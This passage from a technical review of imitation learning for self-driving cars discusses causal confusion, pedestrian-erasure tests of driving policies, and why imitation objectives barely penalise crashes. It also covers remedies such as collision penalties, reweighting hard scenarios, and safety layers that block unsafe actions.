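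Another option is to hide the signal only some of the time, as ChauffeurNet did with the car's past motion during training. De Haan and colleagues tried random hiding on MountainCar and the hopping robot, and it helped much less than their own method. Their method trains one network to act on any subset of the inputs, tries different subsets in the environment and keeps the one that earns the most reward. The search took only tens of episodes on these two tasks, but it requires a reward and a safe place for trials. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a reward by controlling the state in which each episode begins and using the results to decide which inputs to hide. They tested this on two simple control problems.

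In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research organisation KE:SAI describes a camera-based driving policy and identifies two risky inputs, which it introduces late in training. One is the car's speed. A policy that simply maintains its current speed predicts most recorded driving well but brakes too late when the car ahead slows. The other is a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route, which a policy may steer towards even when one lies off the road. The network first learns to interpret images, then to plan with speed as an input, and finally to use target points. In the last stage, training hides each point with a probability of 0.91, so all three are missing in 75 per cent of the examples (0.91³).

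With the same computing budget, adding the target points last worked better than giving them to the planner from the start. That comparison covered only target points, so it does not show that adding speed late prevents copying.

### Demonstrators with better information

A policy may also learn a false signal because the real cause of the expert's action is missing from the policy's input. In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that receives the exact position and speed of every road user. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording pairs an image of a van with a braking action. A policy trained on that example can learn to brake for vans, because the pedestrian does not appear in the image.

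*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the demonstrator so that it ignores road users whom the policy's cameras cannot capture. The demonstrator also brakes for nearby visible hazards instead of relying on exact predictions of their movement, and slows down at night and in heavy rain. With the same network and amount of data, the policy's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The demonstrator itself scored 73 on the long routes both before and after the change, so the policy improved because the demonstrations were easier to imitate.

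Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same principle applies to human demonstrations. It could, because a driver may respond to a glance or a sound that the car's sensors do not record.

A planner can also learn a shortcut from a demonstrator that is too consistent. Gerstenecker and colleagues used a demonstrator that pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the data a car that has begun to turn out nearly always has a clear road. To test whether their planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear, they manually rotated the car while traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The problem had not shown up in the planner's closed-loop score on the same two-kilometre benchmark, which was 74.7, slightly higher than its demonstrator's.

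### Removing the pedestrian from the image

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether a pedestrian affects what a policy plans. They took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered versions of each. In one, software erased the pedestrian and filled in the background. In the other, the pedestrian remained but the scene was made to look like night. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5 per cent of the erased versions and 89.9 per cent of the night versions.

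The researchers gave these frames to six publicly released policies. Three were conventional planning networks, and three were vision-language-action models, which build on language models that accept images. Five had learned from real driving, and SimLingo had learned in CARLA. For each frame they calculated

*F* = average distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian

*I* = average distance between the plans for normal and night-style lighting

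Both averages cover the 2.5 seconds that all six policies plan ahead. Clearance is the distance from the car to the pedestrian's recorded position at the same moment, minus 1.4 metres to allow for half the car's width and the pedestrian's body. A response counted as genuine avoidance if *F* was at least 0.5 metres and the pedestrian's presence raised the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. If there was a plan for the darkened image, *F* also had to exceed *I*.

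The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so leaving the plan unchanged was usually correct. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated every scene with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. With the pedestrian removed from the image, the six policies produced 4,428 plans across the three speeds, and 787 of these came within 1 metre of where she would have been. Restoring her to the image produced genuine avoidance in only 15 of those 787 cases (1.9 per cent). The median change in planned distance was at most 0.08 metres for every policy.

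Further tests used nuScenes frames recorded in Boston and Singapore. Hazard sensitivity in the table is scored from −1 to 1 and combines four measures of how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57, which is only a rough reference because those paths differ from the policies' plans for other reasons too. The last column is the average *F* divided by the average *I*.

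| Policy | Planned distance relative to human | Hazard sensitivity | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian erased (%) | *F* / *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 0.44 |
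| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.25 |

Darkening the image moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 per cent faster when the image was darkened. It had few collisions mainly because its plans were short, and erasing the pedestrian added only a few more collisions.

Before analysing the Singapore frames from nuScenes, the researchers fixed seven predictions based on the Boston frames. Four held, including the stronger effect of lighting and the ranking of policies by planned distance. The prediction that hazard sensitivity would stay below 0.15 failed because the uncertainty ranges extended to 0.18 for DiffusionDrive and 0.20 for DiffusionDriveV2.

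The figure of 1.9 per cent is less certain than the general result. Image editing is a minor concern, since traces of the erasure account for only 5 to 17 per cent of its measured effect, but the altered speeds are a bigger one. AutoVLA, for example, receives four successive frames, which contradict an input speed of 8 metres per second if the recorded car was stationary. The pedestrian may also have stepped out only because the real car had stopped. At the recorded speeds, one of the 53 plans that needed a reaction showed genuine avoidance, which is the same rate but from very few cases.

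The clearance measure can also fail to count a successful stop as avoidance. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead of a car doing 8 metres per second. A plan that drives straight through her averages 5 metres from her over 2.5 seconds, because the car moves away again after the impact. A plan that brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 2 metres short averages only 4.1 metres, so it would not count as avoidance. The true rate could therefore be higher than 1.9 per cent. But such stops would shorten the planned distance considerably, and the median plan hardly changed.

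All these plans are open-loop, so each policy had one chance to respond. On the road it would plan again a fraction of a second later and might brake then, but the delay would use up part of the stopping distance. The 2.5-second limit is less of a problem, because in all 787 cases the car would come close to the pedestrian within that time.

The test shows that the pedestrian had little influence on the plans, but not what the policies relied on instead. A policy might copy its own speed, fail to recognise the pedestrian, or have had too few similar examples in training. SimLingo's results may partly reflect the difference between CARLA's images and real ones.

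### Does closed-loop training remove the confusion?

In behavioural cloning, the speed-copying policy is wrong at one step in 72. In closed loop, the same mistake takes the car past the point where the human stopped, and every later step also counts as an error. Generative adversarial imitation learning and rewards for staying close to the human's path both penalise these errors, so copying the car's own motion is no longer a good strategy.

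Canevaro and colleagues provide the best evidence from driving. They trained policies with and without the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turn rate, and tested them on nuPlan with log replay. Adding these inputs lowered the score of their cloned network from 54.90 to 53.64, and that of a smaller cloned network with a different design from 61.25 to 54.76. When they trained the first network in closed loop with their distance reward, the same inputs raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that closed-loop training teaches a more accurate relationship between the car's motion and the right action.

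There is less evidence about adversarial training. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL learned to control the hopping robot equally well with and without the misleading previous action, and concluded that causal confusion was not a problem for it. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games. Kuefler and colleagues trained both cloned and GAIL policies, but did not distinguish between the two when they warned about previous actions.

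Closed-loop training can expose a false signal only if the policy's own actions break the link between that signal and the right response. Suppose a car in the next lane brakes for the same pedestrian. Under log replay, it brakes at the same moment in every rollout, so a policy that copies that car earns as much reward as one that responds to the pedestrian. Reliance on false signals may partly explain why Bronstein and colleagues found lower success on routes the human had not taken. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that planners trained in open loop rely on such signals. Their own policy lost fewer points than Flow Planner when the other vehicles became reactive, which suggests that it relies on them less.

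Penalizing collisions does not ensure that a policy responds to hazards either, because the policy can reduce collisions by driving more slowly everywhere. DiffusionDriveV2, whose training included reinforcement learning, had the highest hazard sensitivity of the six policies in Yang and colleagues' study, but it was only 0.10.

Closed-loop training therefore probably removes much of the tendency to copy the car's own motion, but the network can still rely on false signals that the simulator preserves. A more direct test would be to train the same network in open loop and in closed loop, then compare both versions on the same scenes with the pedestrian erased. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues plan to train the vision-language-action models further on local data and repeat the tests.

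## Rare dangers and the missing cost of a crash

Suppose a policy recovers well when it drifts, and brakes because of the pedestrian rather than its own falling speed. It may still hit people far too often, because imitation treats a collision as just one more departure from human driving. The argument has three steps:

1. Recordings of human driving contain few dangerous situations and almost no crashes.
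2. Imitation objectives weight situations by how often they occur, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.
3. A policy can therefore come close to a perfect score on such an objective and still crash much more often than people do.

Few dispute that dangerous events are rare in driving data. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, describes collisions, near misses and extreme cut-ins as extremely rare in driving logs. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) adds that recoveries are also scarce, so the training data contains few examples that contrast the human's choice with a similar but unsafe one. Careful drivers make the shortage worse because they slow down early and seldom have to escape an emergency.

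### How little a crash adds to the objective

Suppose one recorded time step in 100,000 shows a driver braking hard for someone who has stepped out late. If a cloned policy gives this braking a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, its log-likelihood on that step falls by log 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over all the steps, the drop is 0.000045. The policy could make up for it by raising the probability of the recorded action in every other step from 0.80000 to 0.80004. Its behavioural cloning loss would then be about the same as that of a policy that gives the braking a probability of 0.9.

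An ideal version of generative adversarial imitation learning minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the human's. Let *q* be the fraction of its time that the policy spends in crash states, which the human never visits, and suppose the rest of its driving matches the human's perfectly. In ordinary states, the policy's occupancy is then (1 − *q*) times the human's, and the midpoint of the two is (1 − *q*/2) times the human's. In crash states, the human's share is zero, the policy's is *q* and the midpoint is *q*/2. The divergence is

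½ [−log(1 − *q*/2)] + ½ [(1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*/2)) + *q* log 2]

When *q* is small, everything except the last term cancels almost exactly, which leaves

divergence ≈ ½ *q* log 2 ≈ 0.35*q*

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

If one ten-second rollout in 100 ends in a collision that takes up its last second, *q* is 0.001 and the collisions add 0.00035 to a divergence that can be as high as 0.69. They add the same amount whether the car hits a bollard or a child. If a policy's positions in the lane have the same standard deviation as human drivers', say 20 centimetres, but average one centimetre further left, that harmless difference alone gives a divergence of about 0.0003. Correcting the lane position would therefore improve the training objective almost as much as eliminating every collision.

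The argument applies only to imperfect imitation, since a policy with a divergence of zero would crash as often as the human drivers. By the same formula, a policy with a total divergence of *J* can spend at most about 2.9*J* of its time in crash states. To guarantee no more than one crash step in a million, training would have to bring the divergence below 0.00000035, which is far too small to check with ordinary amounts of data. Very good imitation can still leave many crashes. Bronstein and colleagues' best policy collided about fifteen times as often as the replayed human drivers.

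Distance from the human driver's path is also a poor guide to danger. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people to compare planned paths with the human driver's in 151 unusual scenes and decide whether each plan introduced a new danger. Poutine, a planner based on a vision-language model, stayed closest to the human's path, with an average distance of 2.44 metres over five seconds, but introduced a danger in 65 per cent of scenes. RAP, a more conventional network, averaged 2.62 metres and introduced a danger in 51 per cent. Poutine introduced a collision risk in 17 per cent of scenes, and RAP in 9 per cent.

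These are not crash rates, because the list of 32 dangers included poor-quality driving and the annotators also flagged risks that might only materialise later. For any one planner, larger deviations tended to be more dangerous. But a small deviation towards another car can be worse than a large one away from it, and average distance does not measure direction.

### When the discriminator recognises a crash

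One defense of adversarial imitation is that the reward at the moment of a crash matters more than the average. Human drivers almost never visit crash states, so a good discriminator's output *D* is close to 0 there. If the reward is log *D*, the policy receives −6.9 when *D* is 0.001 and −13.8 when *D* is one in a million, compared with −0.69 for a step of ordinary driving. The policy can then learn to avoid crashes without anyone defining a crash. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − *D*), penalizes crashes much less. It gives 0 for a crash step where *D* is 0 and 0.69 for an ordinary step, so a crash step never earns more than 0.69 less than an ordinary one.

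Even with log *D*, the penalty depends on how unusual a state is rather than how harmful. Stopping in the middle of an empty junction for no reason might be penalised as heavily as hitting a cyclist. Light contact is a particular problem because it looks much like a close pass. If a car brushes a parked van where a human would have left 20 centimetres, the discriminator's output might be 0.3, which makes the penalty only half a point larger than for ordinary driving.

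The discriminator also learns about crashes mainly from the policy's own rollouts. With *q* at 0.001, a batch of 1,000 steps contains one crash step on average, and crashes become rarer as the policy improves. The reply is therefore partly right. A discriminator can penalize violent, obvious crashes, but is less reliable for minor or rare ones.

### Ending the rollout at a collision

Many simulators stop a rollout when the car collides. If every step earns a positive reward, a policy that crashes loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. In the earlier highway example, with a discriminator output of 0.5, a policy that crashed at step 40 of 100 lost about 42 points.

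The size of this penalty depends on how many steps are left and how human the rest of the drive would have looked, and has little to do with harm. A crash at step 95 loses only about 3.5 points, because only five steps are left. In an unfamiliar emergency, the discriminator might output 0.05 whatever the policy does, so a crash at step 40 would lose only 3 points. The incentive to avoid a crash can therefore be weakest in the rare situations where it matters most.

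With the reward log *D*, which is always negative, the effect reverses. A crash at step 40 avoids a loss of 42 points if *D* would have been 0.5 over the remaining steps, and 180 points if it would have been 0.05. A designer who uses such a reward has to either add a crash penalty larger than the avoided loss or let the rollout continue after the crash.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) ended each run when the car collided, arrived or reached a time limit. They gave a negative reward at every step to encourage the car to arrive quickly, so crashing early would have been an easy way to stop accumulating negative reward. They prevented this with an extremely large penalty for colliding.

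Ending episodes at collisions can work well. When Canevaro and colleagues removed this rule from their method, the policy's score in reactive traffic fell by about seven points. But the rule adds the designer's judgement that crashes are bad, so the result doesn't show what imitation achieves by itself.

### Would more recordings help?

A larger dataset would contain more of the missing dangers, but it could still miss the rarest ones. The dataset in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. A danger that arises once in a million miles would appear in it five or six times on average, but one that arises once in 5.6 million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of not appearing.

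Doubling the data doubles the expected number of examples of each danger, but their share of the objective stays the same. More data could still be enough, because a larger network may learn the rare cases once it can improve little on the common ones.

The most encouraging result comes from the Waymo report, whose researchers tested models of increasing size in simulated 30-second drives. Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training, following a power law in which each doubling removes a similar proportion of the failures, down to a floor. However, a drive counted as a failure if the policy either caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human had, so the combined figure does not show how quickly collisions fell.

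Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based policies at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The error on recorded drives kept falling as the data grew. In closed loop, the average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. Larger planning networks did not help. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. The closed-loop test used two highway scenarios with little traffic, so it mainly measured lane keeping and is stronger evidence about drifting than about rare dangers. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found a power law in open loop but a different pattern in closed loop, and concluded that the mix of situations in the data plays a key role.

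In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported collisions separately. They trained cloned policies on 100 to 80,000 scenes and tested them on new scenes. The rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18.3 per cent with 100 training scenes to 7.3 per cent with 5,000, and was still 7.3 per cent with 80,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached 2.3 per cent with 10,000 scenes.

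The cloned network had only 1.4 million parameters at every data size, so a larger one might have kept improving with more data. But the reinforcement learning network was slightly smaller, which suggests that size was not the only obstacle. The comparison is loose because the reinforcement learning policy also trained among copies of itself.

Jeon and colleagues also examined what the networks had learned about nearby vehicles by training simple classifiers to predict each vehicle's future position from the policy network's internal activity. With more data, the cloned network became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still gave similar weight to nearby vehicles whether they were approaching or moving away. Before collisions, the signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, which leaves about eight metres at 30 km/h.

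Near-accidents may also need more examples than ordinary driving does. Cao and colleagues describe a car turning left across oncoming traffic. It should turn if the oncoming car is slow enough, but wait if that car is slightly faster. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a policy trained on few examples may choose something in between and roll halfway into the junction. The data must include cases on both sides of the boundary between turning and waiting.

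*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for scaling in simulation. In CARLA, a planner that produced a single best plan improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which learns a distribution of possible plans and samples from it, kept improving up to the largest dataset. It learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind only when trained on enough data. Its final success rate was 72.7 per cent.

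In that study, a scripted expert drove the routes, and the researchers included rare, dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in ordinary traffic. The study therefore supports collecting more data and changing the mix of scenarios together.

Tests on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of dangerous situations, also suggest that the mix of training scenes matters. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found that 95.9 per cent of the planner DiffusionDrive's collisions were planning failures despite reliable detection. Further training on artificially dangerous scenes cut its collision rate from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. *CriticalScenes* (2026) used a similar approach to cut another planner's rate from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but a third planner, UniAD, improved only modestly in closed loop. A shortage of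 dangerous examples therefore explains many of these collisions, though a large number remain after researchers add such examples.

### Adding a cost for collisions

The most direct remedy is to specify the cost of a crash. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this with more than 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The aim is to maximise

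E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] + λ E_data[ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

The first term is the expected return in simulation, the second is the usual cloning objective, and λ sets the weight of imitation. SAC trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate the return *Q*(*s*, *a*), and adds a bonus for the policy's entropy *H*(π). In practice, the policy therefore maximises

E_π[ *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *H*(π) ] + λ E_data[ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

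Both the recordings and the reward guide the policy in familiar situations, but the policy depends mainly on the reward in situations the recordings do not cover.

Because imitation already teaches ordinary driving, the reward could be simple. It is the sum of two penalties:

*R*_collision = min(*d* − 1, 0)

*R*_off-road = −1 − *e*, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and *e* is how far the car is past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The collision penalty is −0.6 per step at 40 centimetres from another vehicle and −1 on contact. A car half a metre inside the road's edge receives −0.5. These graded penalties produced fewer failures than a plain −1 for each step with an accident, probably because the policy also learned from near misses.

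The reward still does not measure harm, since the penalty for contact is the same at any speed. Lu and colleagues also discounted future penalties steeply. With a discount factor of 0.92 and fifteen steps a second, a penalty two seconds away has only 8 per cent of its full weight.

They compared BC-SAC with cloning, MGAIL and SAC without imitation. All other road users replayed their recorded movements for ten seconds, and any collision or departure from the road counted as a failure. They picked out the hardest segments with a difficulty classifier like the one Bronstein and colleagues used. The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. Progress is the distance the policy covered on the full test set, relative to the human driver.

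| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All test data | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.06 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.57 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.05 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.63 |

On the hardest 1 per cent of segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL, with roughly 31 failures against 51 in about 1,200 segments. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.31 percentage points for BC-SAC and 0.95 for MGAIL. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

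On the full test set, MGAIL had the lower failure rate, though the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. It also drove considerably farther. So in ordinary traffic, the collision penalty brought no measurable gain in safety and made the car slower. The full test set came from a different collection of recordings than the harder subsets, which may explain why some policies did worse on it than on the hardest half.

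Slower driving could also explain some of the improvement on hard segments. Dividing the failure rates by the distance covered gives about 3.0 for BC-SAC and 4.4 for MGAIL, so BC-SAC's rate is still about a third lower. This correction is rough because the progress figures come from the full test set. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety.

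The reward alone was not enough. SAC without imitation covered only 71 per cent of the human's distance, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

### Changing the weights instead of the reward

The same experiments test the claim that imitation neglects dangers because they are rare. Lu and colleagues trained each policy both on the full set of 6.4 million segments and on the hardest 10 per cent of a separate collection of 4 million. The second training set had only 400,000 segments but gave difficult situations much more weight. The table shows how the choice of training set changed failure rates on the hardest 1 per cent of test segments.

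| Policy | Trained on all segments | Trained on hardest 10% | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.74 | 5.79 | 41% |
| MGAIL | 7.28 | 4.21 | 42% |
| SAC | 5.29 | 4.33 | 18% |
| BC-SAC | 3.72 | 2.59 | 30% |

Every policy did better with a sixteenth of the data, and the two that relied on imitation alone improved most. The frequency argument predicts this, although the two training sets came from different collections and variation between runs makes the exact percentages uncertain. Such selection has a limit. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1 per cent (40,000 segments), the cloned policy's failure rate rose again to 7.66 per cent and BC-SAC's rose to 3.61 per cent, so BC-SAC did better with the small dataset.

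Selecting difficult data and penalising collisions also work together. The policy trained with the penalty failed roughly half as often as MGAIL when both trained on all segments, and still clearly less often when both trained on the hard ones.

### Which failures remained

Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures from difficult test segments by cause, 40 for each of two policies.

| Cause | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
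|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object while passing it | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Collided after running a red light | 2 | 1 |
| Collided after entering another lane or merging badly | 0 | 7 |
| Was hit after departing from the recorded drive | 6 | 15 |

Both columns add up to 40, so the counts show the mix of failures rather than how often each kind occurred. Clipping was the most common failure for MGAIL. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit collision penalty. In one example, it hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room.

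BC-SAC's most common failure was being hit by another road user after BC-SAC departed from the recorded drive. Under log replay, the other vehicle could not brake or steer away, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic. Leaving them out would reduce BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest segments from 2.59 to about 1.6 per cent and MGAIL's from 4.21 to about 3.6. The reduced rates are approximate because the 80 cases came from two levels of difficulty. Even so, log replay probably makes BC-SAC's advantage look smaller than it is.

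The seven lane failures are a new weakness. The reward doesn't cover traffic rules, so the policy has to learn them from imitation, and it can move into the path of one vehicle while avoiding another.

### Imitation and safety at a roundabout

Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) directly compared imitation and safety in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*. They wanted simulated traffic that drove like people without crashing often. Their recordings came from one busy German roundabout, with 1,200 scenarios for training and 128 for testing. Each policy controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path.

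They trained one group of policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A collision deducted 2 points, and each step added up to 0.1 points for speed, with the maximum at 50 km/h. At ten steps a second, a crash cancels only two seconds of fast driving. By the test that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards, this function gives a higher score to a car that drives fast for three seconds and then crashes than to one that stays parked.

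SGAIL adds the discriminator's reward and this hand-written reward in equal parts. MOPPO, the researchers' own method, keeps them separate and calculates how each would change the policy. If the two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. In the table, distance is the average gap from the human driver's position over 15 seconds, and collisions are the percentage of scenarios with at least one collision.

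| Policy | Traffic during training | Distance (m) | Collisions, replayed traffic (%) | Collisions, reactive traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | none | 13.16 | 86 | 82 |
| GAIL | replayed | 4.66 | 40 | 78 |
| PPO | replayed | 8.13 | 17 | 40 |
| PPO | both kinds | 6.38 | 17 | 21 |
| SGAIL | replayed | 6.11 | 32 | 77 |
| MOPPO | replayed | 4.60 | 28 | 66 |
| MOPPO | both kinds | 4.65 | 10 | 32 |

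Among the policies trained in replayed traffic, GAIL stayed much closer to the human than PPO did but collided more than twice as often. Cloning was worse on both measures, so the trade-off appears only among policies that can stay reasonably close to the human. The trade-off is avoidable, since MOPPO trained with both kinds of traffic stayed as close to the human as GAIL and had the lowest collision rate in replayed traffic.

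The study does not include a GAIL policy trained with both kinds of traffic, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from combining the rewards and how much from more varied training. Variety clearly helped, reducing MOPPO's collision rate from 28 to 10 per cent. The absolute rates are high partly because the test is hard. Even a rule-based driver designed to avoid collisions at intersections collided in 24 per cent of the replayed scenarios.

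The ranking changed when the other cars could react. GAIL's collision rate nearly doubled, although reactive cars should be easier to avoid than cars that repeat a recording. It had been trained only with replayed traffic and apparently learned to fit in with those particular movements. The better MOPPO policy's collision rate rose from 10 to 32 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for PPO trained with the same mix of traffic. PPO, which used the hand-written reward without imitation, was therefore safer in reactive traffic but drove less like a human.

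## Adding rewards, safety constraints and self-play

A collision penalty reduces crashes but doesn't rule them out, because a policy can still trade a small risk of crashing for faster or more humanlike driving. Engineers can instead block dangerous actions just before the car takes them. They can also drop imitation altogether and train the policy on a hand-written reward, either in recorded traffic or among copies of itself.

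### Blocking unsafe choices

Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022), in *SHAIL*, combined generative adversarial imitation learning with a check on every decision. Their policy picks an option, such as reaching 5 m/s in two seconds, and a simple controller holds the acceleration this requires. Before each choice, a predictor assumes that all other vehicles will keep their present velocity and marks the options that would then lead to a collision. The probability of option *o* is

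π(*o* | *s*) ∝ *p*_safe(*s*, *o*) × ψ(*o* | *s*)

where ψ is the learned preference and *p*_safe is 1 or 0. Suppose ψ gives 0.5 to speeding up, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking, and the predictor rules out speeding up. The policy then holds speed with a probability of 0.6 and brakes with a probability of 0.4. The hardest braking option is always available, so the policy never runs out of choices. The car also abandons an option midway if the predictor begins to expect a collision.

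The researchers tested this on a roundabout in the United States. The car followed its recorded path and controlled only its speed. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, but could brake to avoid a collision that would not have been the car's fault. The table gives the percentage of drives without a collision, averaged over five training runs for the learned policies.

| Policy | Vehicles from the training recording | Vehicles from a new recording |
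|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 66.2 | 56.3 |
| BC | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| GAIL | 68.3 | 51.6 |
| Options without the safety layer | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| SHAIL | 77.7 | 64.4 |

The layer improved on ordinary GAIL by 9 points on familiar vehicles and 13 on new ones. It added about 25 points in both tests over a policy that commits to an option and cannot abandon it, but that comparison overstates the layer's value because such a policy does worse than GAIL.

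SHAIL still collided in 22 and 36 per cent of drives. The safety layer blocks only the collisions it predicts, and its predictions assume constant velocity, which is a poor forecast at a roundabout, where cars keep turning, slowing and pulling away. SHAIL's accelerations also differed from human ones far more than GAIL's did, because each option holds a fixed acceleration.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

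Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, replaced the single forecast with a worst case. They call an action safe if the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other road users do within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. In symbols, an action is safe if *w*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0, where

*w*(*s*, *a*) = min over the car's later manoeuvres { max over the others' behaviour and all later times of *d* }

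and *d* is the gap to the nearest vehicle or road edge with a minus sign in front. The method works in five steps.

1. The network proposes an acceleration along the road and another across it.
2. A planner divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes. For the centre of each box, it works out an emergency stop and simple evasive manoeuvres, and compares them with the whole area that each other vehicle could reach.
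3. A limit on how quickly *w* can change extends the result from the centre to the rest of the box. For example, if the worst-case gap is 2 metres and each extra 1 m/s² can shrink it by at most 4 metres, all accelerations within 0.5 m/s² are safe too.
4. A proposal in a safe box passes unchanged, while a proposal in an unsafe box moves to the nearest safe one.
5. The car stores the fallback manoeuvre that made its choice safe. If it finds no safe box at the next step, it carries out that manoeuvre.

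If the car has a safe action at the start, it therefore has one at every later step. This holds only if the car knows where everyone is, moves as its equations predict, and encounters no one who exceeds the assumed limits. The method also ignores vehicles behind the car, because a driver determined to hit it from behind could make most situations unsafe.

In tests on recordings from a straight stretch of German highway, GAIL crashed or left the road in 11 or 13 per cent of drives, depending on the type of policy network. Adding a collision penalty to its reward didn't help, with rates of 11 and 22 per cent, possibly because the dataset was small. With the safety layer, the rate was 0.00 to two decimal places, but the car strayed roughly 30 per cent further from the human driver's path over four seconds.

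Geiger and Straehle also examined whether the safety layer must be present during training. If engineers add it only afterwards, it may push the car into situations the policy never met in training, such as driving on the hard shoulder, from which it has not learned to return. They prove that the imitation error can then grow with the square of the episode length, while training with the layer keeps the growth linear. In their experiment on a straight highway, however, the two versions imitated the human driving almost equally well.

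The guarantee would be much harder to maintain on city streets. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres to the side of the car's path, and the layer considers only braking. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 4.3 metres to stop, so once it is closer than that, it has to pass her. A 4.5-metre car needs 1.1 seconds to get clear. If the designer assumes she moves at no more than 1.5 m/s, the layer can let the car pass, because she covers only 1.6 metres in that time. If she might run at 3 m/s, she covers 3.2 metres and the layer can't let the car pass, since driving more slowly would only keep it beside her for longer. The lower limit is wrong for a running child, but the higher one would make cars stop whenever someone stood this close to their path. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that worst-case reasoning can be too cautious, and suggest stricter assumptions about what others will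 do.

### Filters and rules in the AlpaSim challenge

Cloned planners still need correction. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance in recent planners that generate their plans by diffusion or a similar method. NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge tested camera-based policies in closed loop, using scenes reconstructed from real drives. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress. The other traffic follows its recorded movements.

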